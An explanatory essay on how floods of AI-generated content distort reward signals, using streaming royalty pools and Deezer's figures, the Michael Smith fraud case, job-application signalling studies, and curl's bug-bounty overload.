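# How floods of synthetic content degrade reward signals on platforms and in training data

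## What a reward signal is and how synthetic content can distort it

Online platforms and AI developers need to know what people value, but they cannot observe it directly, so they rely on proxies, which are stand-ins they can measure. A music service counts how often people play a song as a proxy for how much they enjoy it, and it pays musicians and picks recommendations largely by that count. Shops rank goods by star ratings, social feeds rank posts by clicks, and AI developers train models on the answers that human raters preferred. A proxy becomes a reward signal when it determines what a system pays, promotes or learns to produce.

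Generative models have changed the conditions under which these signals work. Synthetic content is text, sound, images or video that comes wholly or mostly from such a model, and it costs very little to make. A content flood occurs when synthetic content drives up submissions faster than a system can check or sample them. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, although these tracks draw only 1 to 3% of its streams. AI-generated pages are also being added to the web, where developers collect training data.

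The proxies were imperfect even before the flood of synthetic content. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes why a play may not reflect the listener's taste: people put on music to sleep or exercise, play it for children or party guests, and share accounts. Spotify added a button that lets listeners exclude a playlist from their taste profile. Such errors do limited harm as long as nobody profits from them.

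### One song, several systems

Suppose an independent singer uploads a song to Spotify through a distributor, a firm that delivers recordings to streaming services. At first Spotify has little information about the song beyond its genre, release date and similar facts. Once people start playing the song, their plays serve several purposes.

Spotify uses play counts to determine how much it pays rights holders. According to its guide to royalties, it pays by share of streams rather than a fixed price per play. If an artist accounts for 1% of all streams in a country, the artist's rights holders receive 1% of the recording royalties that Spotify pays there. Economists and musicians call this a pro rata pool. A track also needs at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months to earn any recording royalties.

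Recommendations draw on the same behaviour. Searches, plays, skips and saves feed what Spotify calls a listener's "taste profile", the most important input to its personalised suggestions. If many users pick the same song from a page of search results, Spotify also becomes likely to recommend it to others who search for similar things. McEvoy (2025) points out in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* that artists also use listening data to plan tours and promotion.

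Spotify's penalties for fake plays show how closely these uses are connected. When the company detects such plays, it withholds the royalties, removes the plays from public counts and charts, and stops them from helping the song in recommendations. A fake play that escapes detection can therefore distort royalties, counts, charts, and recommendations.

The song may also end up as training data. Suno, which makes models that generate songs from written prompts, told a US court in 2024 that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, Music Business Worldwide reports. Data that a hacker shared with 404 Media pointed to YouTube, Deezer and the lyrics site Genius as sources. Suno has since moved towards licensed music. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its v6 models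 of September 2026 were trained on Warner and BMG recordings. *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (ArtistDirect, 2026) adds that they also use user preference data, which records which outputs people liked better.

Developers who collect music at this scale cannot listen to it all, so they need a proxy for quality. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one. The team trained a model to predict the score that listeners would give a song, then used the predicted scores to rank songs within each genre and sort them into seven grades. It discarded the lowest grade, roughly the bottom 1%, and trained its music model on the middling and weaker songs first and the best songs last. The team then used the same predictor to score songs that the music model generated, and trained the model further on those scores. If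 the predictor overrates a certain polished sound, that error affects both the choice of training songs and the reward.

How far plays themselves shape training is less clear. Suno's description of its early data suggests that it took nearly everything, popular or not. But researchers have built the link. Husain and Herremans (2026), in *APEX*, took some 248,000 AI-generated songs from Suno and its competitor Udio and turned each song's play count into a score from 0 to 100:

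s = 100 × (p / 100)^3.106

Here p is the percentage of songs in the collection that the song outranks in plays. A song at the 80th percentile scores 50 and one in the middle scores only about 12, so the formula favours hits. Husain and Herremans suggest that other models could use the score as a training reward. Their own model, which used only the audio, predicted the score weakly, with a correlation of about 0.35. This may be because plays depend heavily on things other than how a song sounds.

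Play counts are still a somewhat useful guide to quality. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) judged music generators by comparing their output with a reference set of pop songs with high play counts. A private collection of high-quality licensed music worked only slightly better as the reference set.

Music models can also learn from listeners without a streaming service in between. For *MusicRL* (2024), researchers collected users' choices between pairs of generated clips and trained a reward model to predict those choices. They then retrained the generator using the scores the reward model gave its outputs. *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training* (2025) included users' listening time directly in the reward.

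### Dilution, fake responses and lost information

Synthetic content can damage these signals in three ways, which often occur together but have different causes.

Dilution is the loss of income or signal for genuine items when many more items share a fixed pool of money or attention. If a month's pool is $10,000 and there are a million plays, a song with 10,000 plays gets 1% of the pool, or $100. If new tracks add 250,000 plays and the pool stays the same, the song's share falls to 0.8% and its income to $80, although it has lost no listeners. An upload that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool, so Deezer's upload figures alone are weak evidence of lost income.

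Attention is different, because an upload that listeners never play can still use it up. If an editor has time to hear 100 randomly chosen submissions, and 1,000 people have each sent in a song, each singer has a one in ten chance of being heard. Adding 9,000 synthetic tracks cuts that chance to one in a hundred. The editor judges songs as well as before, but now hears about ten of the human songs instead of a hundred.

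A fake response is a play, click, vote, review or label that does not express a real person's judgement. Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* similarly defines an artificial stream as one that does not reflect "genuine user listening intent". The typical case is a bot that plays a song over and over. If someone falls asleep to a piano album, the play is not fake, because the person chose the album, but it is a poor guide to what they would like to hear at other times.

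Synthetic content makes fake responses harder to find, although a bot can play a human recording just as well. McEvoy writes that fraudsters used to upload a few tracks and play each one millions of times, which stood out for an unknown song. With a song generator, they can spread the same number of plays over a huge catalogue, a few thousand to each track, so that no single track looks odd.

Information is lost when people can no longer infer anything from an item about its maker's effort or experience. The idea comes from signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. In this theory, a signal is credible when it is costly to send. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge one another's written messages, includes time, effort and reputation among the possible costs. A careful cover letter was evidence about an applicant because most people would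 not take the trouble to write one for a job that did not suit them.

The best evidence on what happens when writing a good proposal no longer takes much effort comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that fitted the job one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price. Employers had good reason to value fit, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a well-fitted proposal fell sharply, and fit no longer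 predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-fitting ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is an extreme case built from data that predate language models, so it does not measure today's market. It does show that the loss falls on able workers rather than employers, who came out about even because they paid lower wages for somewhat weaker workers. Able workers had few other ways to show their ability, since on-site reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

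Something similar probably holds for other kinds of content, though the hiring study does not test it. A detailed hotel review used to suggest that the reviewer had stayed there. A guest who asks a chatbot to write up an honest opinion is not posting a fake review. But if people who never stayed can produce equally detailed reviews, readers can no longer take the detail as evidence of a stay.

### Where Goodhart's law applies

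Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart had earlier made a narrower remark about British monetary policy: statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes his remark.

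The law fully covers fake responses. Plays earn money, so people fake them. It does not cover dilution, in which each song's share shrinks even though every play may be genuine and every count correct. It only partly covers lost information. Employers on Freelancer.com had chosen workers by their proposals for years, so workers already had a reason to write good ones, and proposals stayed informative because good ones took work. They became less informative when writing a good one became easier, though the incentive had not changed.

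### AI-made content, spam and fraud

AI-made content is not necessarily worthless or fraudulent. Xania Monet, an R&B singer who has appeared on the Billboard charts, is an artificial character, but her lyrics come from Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who uses Suno to turn them into songs, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. Many listeners also have AI-made music without realising it. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that more than half of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while about three quarters of the streaming users surveyed believed they had none. And plenty of music is neither fully AI-made nor fully human-made, for example when a band writes and plays a song and has software mix it.

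Spam and fraud are also older than song generators. McEvoy notes that streaming fraud has existed for as long as streaming services have. Fortune (2023) reported that Spotify complained in 2023 of uploaders who flooded services with interchangeable recordings of noise. The plays could be real, since people use rain sounds and white noise to fall asleep. But the uploaders cut the noise into very short tracks, so that two minutes of listening produced four paid streams. This dilution involved neither generative AI nor bots, and it made one of the harmless errors in the play count profitable.

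### Detectors and their errors

Listeners can't reliably tell synthetic songs from human ones. In a survey Deezer commissioned in 2025, nearly all participants failed to tell them apart in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. Platforms therefore use detectors, programs that estimate whether an item came from an AI model.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI items it catches, and its specificity is the share of human items it leaves alone. Deezer's claim that it filters 99.9% of AI-made music, reported in RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026), is about sensitivity. A singer worried about being wrongly flagged needs to know the specificity. Judging a detector requires both figures, because a program that flagged every song would have perfect sensitivity and be useless.

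The reliability of a flag also depends on how common synthetic items are. If a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks 1,000 songs, half of them synthetic, it catches 495 synthetic songs and wrongly flags 5 human ones, so about 1% of its flags are mistakes. If only 10 of the 1,000 songs are synthetic, it catches about 10 and wrongly flags about 10, so about half of its flags are mistakes.

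Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only where a song came from, not whether it is any good or whether real people are playing it. To find fake plays, a service has to examine how the listening accounts behave, which Deezer has done with the help of AI since 2017.

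## Why cheap generation produces floods

A spammer, meaning here anyone who posts items only for what they might earn, will keep posting as long as the average item brings in more than it costs. The expected profit per item is

q × r − (1 − q) × f − c

where q is the chance that the item passes the platform's filter, r is the revenue if it passes, f is the penalty if the platform catches it, and c is the cost of making it.

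### When posting pays

Suppose an item earns $2 if it passes and getting caught costs nothing, so r = $2 and f = 0. A spammer who pays someone $50 to make each item loses money even with no filter. If a generative model makes each item for five cents, posting is profitable whenever q is above 2.5%, so the platform has to stop more than 97.5% of the spammer's items to make posting unprofitable.

Platforms that pay small amounts used to be safe from these floods. When an item cost $50 to make, nobody would make one just to collect $2, however poor the filter was. Now that an item can cost five cents, a payment of ten cents attracts spammers unless the filter stops at least half of what they send.

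Free retries help the spammer too. If the filter stops 97% of items, posting one item will probably earn nothing, but posting 100 costs $5, gives a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and brings in $6 on average. Banning the account does little if the spammer can open another. If each caught item cost the spammer $1, for example through a lost deposit, posting would pay only if more than 35% of items passed, so a much weaker filter would be enough to deter spam. But honest people whose work the filter wrongly rejected would lose $1 as well.

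The cost of making an item also affects how big the flood gets. If a site shares $1,000 a month equally among all posted items and filters nothing, people who post for money will add items until the average payment falls to the cost of making one. That happens at 20 items if each costs $50, and at 20,000 if each costs five cents.

### The cost to the receiver

When spammers calculate whether an item is worth sending, they leave out the work somebody else must do to check it. That work stays the same however little the sender spent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, have described it in detail.

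In 2019 the curl project started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws. By July 2025 it had uncovered 81 genuine flaws and paid out over $90,000, lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). That is about $1,100 per flaw, far more than it costs to have a chatbot write a report. Three or four of the security team's seven members review each report, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours, so one report can take 1.5 to 12 hours of their combined time. Some members may have only three hours a week for curl, and eight time-wasting reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote.

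About 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 identified a real flaw. At that rate, the team would have to read about 20 reports to find one, which would take at least 30 hours.

How much of this was due to AI is uncertain. Stenberg could identify only about a fifth of the reports as "AI slop", though he suspected that AI was behind many of the others. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, argued that the real issue was that a report takes so little effort to submit and so much to dismiss.

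The team first tried to deter bad reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. In *Death by a thousand slops* he also considered a fee that honest reporters would get back, but thought it hostile for an open project and hard to administer. The remaining option was to remove the reward, and curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that some other open-source maintainers have also closed their bounties.

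Reports to curl fell at first, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, warned that the dip might be temporary, because the project had also moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. Some slop still came in. In April, after curl had returned to HackerOne, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described "a massive load of good reports", arriving on average every 20 hours. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16%, according to a summary of Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, even though nearly every report now showed signs of AI help.

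AI tools were getting better at finding flaws, which probably accounts for a good part of this change. The end of curl's bounty may also have put off people who were just guessing, but it can't explain what happened at other projects. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg lists Firefox, the Linux kernel and more than twenty others whose developers had noticed the same change.

There were still too many good reports for the team to handle. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, counted 18 new reports in 24 hours, as many as curl received in two months two years earlier. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so its maintainers could rest. In November, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them and classed 36 as ordinary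 bugs. Nearly all the reports pointed to something worth fixing, and there was no bounty, but the maintainers still spent days working through them.

Submissions to the bug bounty platform HackerOne rose 76% in the year to March, while the share that reported real vulnerabilities held steady at about 25%, according to AI Directory's *ai generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*. Reviewers therefore had about 76% more bad reports to read. At its competitor Bugcrowd, submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

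### How effort works as a signal

People who can't check everything often use signs of effort as a shortcut. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used a simple example to explain why this can work.

Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart, but can see how much education each has. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but a level of education y costs the workers worth 2 only y/2, while it costs the others y.

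Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 available without it. A less able worker would end up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and so doesn't get the education. Only able workers meet the requirement, so the employers' rule is correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 would work equally well.

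Suppose a new tool cuts everyone's cost of meeting the requirement to a hundredth. A less able worker who meets it ends up with 1.985, so both kinds of worker meet it, and employers can't use it to tell them apart. In principle, employers could respond by demanding a hundred times as much education. They can't raise the requirement for a cover letter that way, because a letter can only be so good. And if the tool writes an equally good letter for anyone at no cost, no requirement can separate the two groups.

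*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, shows how badly a market can work when buyers can't judge quality. "Lemons" is American slang for bad cars. In a version of its example with dollar figures, used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and 50% more to buyers, who can't tell which car is which. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. No sensible buyer would pay $1,000. If the price drops to $600, the better cars leave the market, and the average one left is worth only $450 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car, even though buyers value each one more than its owner does.

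Real markets seldom collapse this completely. Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can keep them going. But the same pressure exists wherever readers judge an item by the average of its kind, because the people who put in the most work get the least back for their effort. The essay *the job market for lemons* adds that applicants can't see how carefully an employer will read. If applicants expect a ten-second skim, they stop writing careful letters, and employers who expect AI-written spam stop reading carefully.

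### Evidence from job applications

Galdin and Silbert saw a signal of this kind weaken on Freelancer.com, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications for them. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 63 afterwards, though other changes may have contributed to the rise. Employers also considered more applications, but the increase was smaller, from about 12 per job to 17, judging by their clicks. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that around 60 applications arrive within a few minutes.

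The language model scored each proposal on nine questions. Five dealt with tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post, and four with general qualities such as correct English. The tailoring questions counted double, but a proposal got no credit for them if it nearly duplicated another by the same worker. On this scale from 0 to 18, proposals averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT. Proposals later written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9.

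Employers noticed. By 2024, scoring one standard deviation higher helped a worker only as much as a $15 cut in price, down from $26.

Even before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal. Yet this time predicted a five-star result almost as well after ChatGPT as before. Conscientious workers were still applying, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

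In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market without informative proposals, wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains from the market by 4%. Able workers lost out partly because their costs tended to be somewhat higher, so they struggled to win jobs on price alone. Sellers of good cars leave Akerlof's used-car market for a similar reason.

Other research on the same site found less damage. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied workers who gained access to the site's AI writing tool. Their letters became better tailored and they got more callbacks. But letters in general became less informative, and employers started to rely more on workers' past jobs on the platform. The study found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages, though it covered only six months.

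This does not contradict the observed part of Galdin and Silbert's study, since both studies found that employers came to trust letters less, but it suggests that the simulation overstates the effect on wages. The effect on who gets hired is harder to determine, because employers could fill just as many jobs with somewhat weaker workers at the same pay, and overall matching rates and wages would not change.

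### Who gains from cheap writing

A good programmer who writes poor English may have lost work to a worse programmer who writes well, and AI can correct that. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the weakest writers' letters improved the most. Galdin and Silbert cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which algorithmic help with résumés led to more hires, which doesn't fit the signalling account.

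How much AI tools weaken proposals as a signal to employers may depend on the kind of help the tools give. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, improving a proposal's tailoring by one standard deviation was worth about $27 to a worker, while the same improvement in general qualities such as grammar, tone and mention of relevant skills was worth about $7. An AI tool that only corrects someone's English therefore removes little of the information employers relied on, while one that also tailors the proposal removes a lot.

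But better letters do not always lead to better results. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using such models valued good human-written letters more.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that the writer's purpose also matters. When many workers compete for each job, they all have reason to send the most persuasive letter they can. In a less crowded market, workers might use AI to explain which kinds of jobs suit them, which would help employers. AI can also help people write informative bug reports. By the time curl ended its bounty, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

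Plenty of spam earns nothing. *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), by the law firm Venable, reports that most plays of AI-generated tracks on Deezer in April 2026 were fraudulent and that the service did not pay for them. It also describes a musician who collected more than $8 million from AI songs and bots before he was caught. Such stories may make uploading look more profitable than it usually is.

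Spammers act on what they expect to earn, and they can afford to be wrong for a long time when items cost five cents each, because a thousand failures cost only $50. Stenberg told LWN that people will keep sending AI-written reports as long as marketers tell them it works. Many of the people who sent curl worthless reports seem to have sincerely believed they were helping, and the team had to read those reports too.

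## Music royalty pools

Music streaming services pay for plays rather than uploads, so a spammer earns nothing until somebody or something plays the tracks. Under the pro rata system, a rights holder's payment for the month is

payment = R × s_i / S

where R is the money in the pool, s_i is the number of plays of that rights holder's tracks, and S is the number of plays of all tracks on the service.

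### How fake plays take a share

Suppose the pool holds $1,000,000 and listeners play 250 million tracks in a month, so each play pays $0.004. A singer with 100,000 plays receives $400. If bots add 5 million plays that the service doesn't detect, the total rises to 255 million and each play pays about $0.00392. The owner of the bots collects $19,608. That money comes from everyone else, whose income falls by 1.96%, so the singer receives $392.16. The service pays out $1,000,000 in both cases, so it loses nothing directly.

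A service that catches fake plays has to remove them from S as well as refuse to pay for them. If it left the 5 million plays in S, genuine plays would still earn only $0.00392 each. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the company removes detected fake plays from the pool, so they don't affect other artists' earnings.

In the US, one fake play can take money from two royalty pools. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), an indictment for streaming fraud, explains that one pool pays performers and record companies for the recording, and the other pays songwriters and publishers for the song. A fraudster who owns the song and the recording collects from both pools.

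Uploads that nobody plays add nothing to S, so they don't change either pool, but they still take up storage, clutter search results and need checking. At three minutes each, the 90,000 AI tracks that Deezer receives in a day would take about six months to play. Deezer has decided to delete AI tracks that go six months without a play. Fraudsters can also use unplayed tracks later by having bots stream them.

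### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used bots to collect streaming royalties from 2017 to 2024. The indictment gives the prosecutors' detailed account of his methods. Smith later pleaded guilty to one of the three charges.

Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to register accounts under invented names on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. He usually bought family plans, which cost less per person. He paid with debit cards he obtained by claiming that the invented people worked for his company. The accounts ran on rented cloud computers, where small programs played his songs continuously in browser tabs. He hid that he controlled them all from his home. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

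In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what this could earn. He had 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 streaming accounts, for a total of 1,040 streaming accounts. Each could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays altogether. Smith assumed an average royalty of half a cent per play, which gave $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year.

At that rate, a single account would earn about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. The music trade publication CMU notes that this gap makes the fraud profitable on many services. The actual rate was probably lower than half a cent. In February 2024 Smith wrote that his music had earned $12 million from more than 4 billion plays since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. At 0.3 cents, an account would still have earned about $57 a month.

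Finding enough songs to hide the plays among was harder. Spread over 100 songs, 661,440 daily plays would come to about 6,600 each, enough to attract attention, but over 200,000 songs they would come to only three or four each. Smith wrote to an associate in May 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

Smith's own catalogue was much too small. He first used songs from a music publicist, and later offered to run bots for other musicians for payment or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with a music promoter and the head of an AI music company. Under a contract from February 2019, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of their streaming revenue. At the minimum payment, each song cost between 20 cents and $2.

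The company's head told Smith that they were making "instant music", not music. The files arrived with random strings of letters and numbers for names, so Smith gave them randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Event". By June 2019 he was reporting 88 million plays and about $110,000 a month, and asking for another 10,000 songs so he could spread the plays out further.

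This happened years before Suno and similar services made it easy to generate a convincing song. Smith didn't need convincing songs, since his bots would play anything, though better ones may have helped him avoid notice. In August 2020 the head of the AI company told him the songs were now 10 to 20 times better and could include vocals.

Several companies suspected Smith early on. In March 2018 a distributor warned him that one of his songs showed signs of streaming abuse. In October it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. Smith replied that there was "absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever". That same month he told two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", and his bots started playing AI songs. The warnings seem to have encouraged him to spread his plays across more songs.

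In March 2019, one of the streaming services told another distributor that it believed Smith was committing fraud. He denied that too. In early 2023, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which distributes some songwriting royalties in the US, stopped paying him and questioned him about his plays. His representatives insisted that he had written all the songs himself. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that his bots made 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, about four times the rate he had estimated in 2017.

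Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*, he first pleaded not guilty, then on 19 March 2026 pleaded guilty to the wire fraud conspiracy, which carried a maximum of five years in prison. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (McNamara, 2026, *US Man Pleads Guilty to $8M AI-Driven Streaming Fraud*), less than the $10 million in the indictment or the $12 million Smith had boasted of.

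Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026 (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted close to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters, which the prosecution disputed. The argument might sound plausible because the pro rata formula spreads the loss over everyone on the service in proportion to their plays, so hardly anyone would notice it. The singer in the example lost less than $8. But the small losses add up to everything the fraudster gains, and the most popular artists lose the most money.

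Fraudsters don't always need an enormous catalogue. Music Business Worldwide describes a Danish man who used bots on 689 tracks. A court gave him 18 months in prison in 2024, and a higher court raised the sentence to two years.

### What Deezer has measured

Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI uploads. *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) puts the AI share of daily uploads at about 10% in January 2025. In July 2026, the company announced that the share had passed 50% on peak days by June. The figures in between come from other Deezer statements, WIPO (the UN agency for intellectual property) and news coverage, including We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The fourth column of the table is calculated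 from the second and third.

| Month | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | We Rave You |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | WIPO |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | Deezer |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | Wendel |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | Music In Africa |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | We Rave You |
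| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | about 90,000 | Deezer |

The number of other tracks has hardly changed, apart from a dip in September 2025 that may be due to rounding. AI tracks have therefore added to human uploads rather than replacing them, and the total has grown by about 80%. In October 2026 Wendel again gave a figure of nearly 90,000 a day. Growth may have stopped over the summer, or the company may have repeated its June figure.

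Listening to AI tracks has grown much less. In September 2025 they drew about 0.5% of plays on Deezer, and up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent. Deezer reported in 2026 that AI tracks drew 1 to 3% of plays, and that up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent.

The 85% is a share of plays, but some reports treat it as a share of uploads. We Rave You applies it to the AI-generated content that reaches Deezer. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) says in its headline that most of this uploaded music is fraud. Suppose 100 AI tracks receive 1,000 plays in total. If bots play one track 850 times and people play the other 99 a total of 150 times, 85% of the plays are fraudulent but only 1% of the tracks are involved in fraud. Deezer says fraud is clearly the main purpose of uploading AI tracks. That may be true, but the share of fraudulent plays can't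 establish it.

Deezer also found that 8% of all plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks drew 1% of all plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, they accounted for 0.85 of the 8 percentage points, or about 11% of the fraud. If they drew 3%, they accounted for about 32%. The September 2025 figures give a share of only about 4%.

At least two thirds of the fake plays that Deezer caught were probably on tracks it had not identified as AI. Plays of AI tracks were far more likely to be fake than plays of other tracks, for which the rate works out at about 6 or 7%. But most of the fraud could have happened without song generators.

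Genuine plays of AI tracks cost other musicians little on Deezer. If 15% of AI track plays are genuine, those genuine plays make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays. Once Deezer has removed the fake plays, AI tracks would receive about $1,600 to $4,900 from a $1 million royalty pool. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and says this is why they have a small share of listening. They might earn more on a service that recommends them.

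The figures are a weaker guide to how much money fraud takes, because fake plays earn money only if Deezer misses them. If it caught 80% of them, the 8% of all plays it found to be fake would mean that it missed another 2%, which would take about 2.2% of the pool. Deezer gives error rates for its AI detector in the July statement, but none for its system for finding fake plays.

All of these figures come from one company, Deezer, which uses its own detector and has sold access to it since January 2026. Deezer says the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. With about 90,000 other tracks arriving each day, that would mean at most nine false flags a day. But the detector recognises traces that particular generators leave in the sound, so it may do worse with unfamiliar generators. Deezer says the detector has improved on these, which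 could account for some of the rise in detected uploads.

The totals don't quite match the daily figures either. Deezer counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and, according to Wendel, more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. Even if Deezer had received 90,000 AI tracks a day throughout the first eight months of 2026, the total since January 2025 would be about 35 million. Deezer may have found the rest by scanning older uploads.

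Deezer's statements also cite a forecast by CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Deezer has not measured anything close to that on its own service.

### Payment rules that change the incentive

A service can try to catch more fake plays, or it can change its payment rules so that fake plays earn less. The simplest change is to pay royalties only on tracks that reach a minimum number of plays, such as Spotify's 1,000 a year.

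Requiring a minimum number of plays before a song earns royalties works well against spammers who use no bots. Suppose someone generates 10,000 songs at five cents each, and each song gets 100 genuine plays in a year. At $0.004 a play, the songs cost $500 and bring in $4,000. If each song needs at least 1,000 plays a year to earn royalties, they bring in nothing.

Spotify's rule does much less against bots, which can play each song as often as necessary. At the rate Smith estimated in 2017, he could make about 241 million plays a year. If he had used them all on one service with that rule, he could have spread them over up to 241,000 songs, each with fewer than three plays a day. Splitting the plays equally between four such services would still have allowed about 60,000 songs.

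Musicians with small audiences lose money under a minimum play count. A musician loses only about $4 on a song with 999 plays, but one with 50 songs that each get 900 plays loses $180 a year. That money goes to more popular tracks.

Artist-centric payment gives more weight to plays of artists who meet certain conditions. According to AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI music, Deezer's conditions are at least 1,000 plays a month and 500 different listeners. The listener condition is hard to meet with a few dozen bot accounts, however often each account plays a song.

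Suppose plays of qualifying artists count double, and these artists have 200 million of the 250 million monthly plays in the earlier example. The weighted total is then 450 million, so a play of a qualifying artist earns about $0.0044 and any other play earns $0.0022. A new singer without enough listeners to qualify would earn 44% less, even if all her plays were genuine.

The rule likewise reduces what a fraudster earns if his invented artists don't qualify. The 5 million fake plays would bring in about $11,000 instead of $19,608. If the artists did qualify, the plays would bring in $21,739, more than under the ordinary pro rata rule. Smith's 1,040 accounts gave him enough listeners to qualify, but he would have had to send at least 500 of them to each artist every month. The same accounts playing thousands of unknown artists might have exposed him.

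User-centric payment changes the system more thoroughly. The service divides each subscriber's money only among the artists that this subscriber plays. If subscriber u contributes m_u to royalties and makes s_u plays, of which s_ui are of rights holder i's tracks, then

payment = the sum over all subscribers of m_u × s_ui / s_u

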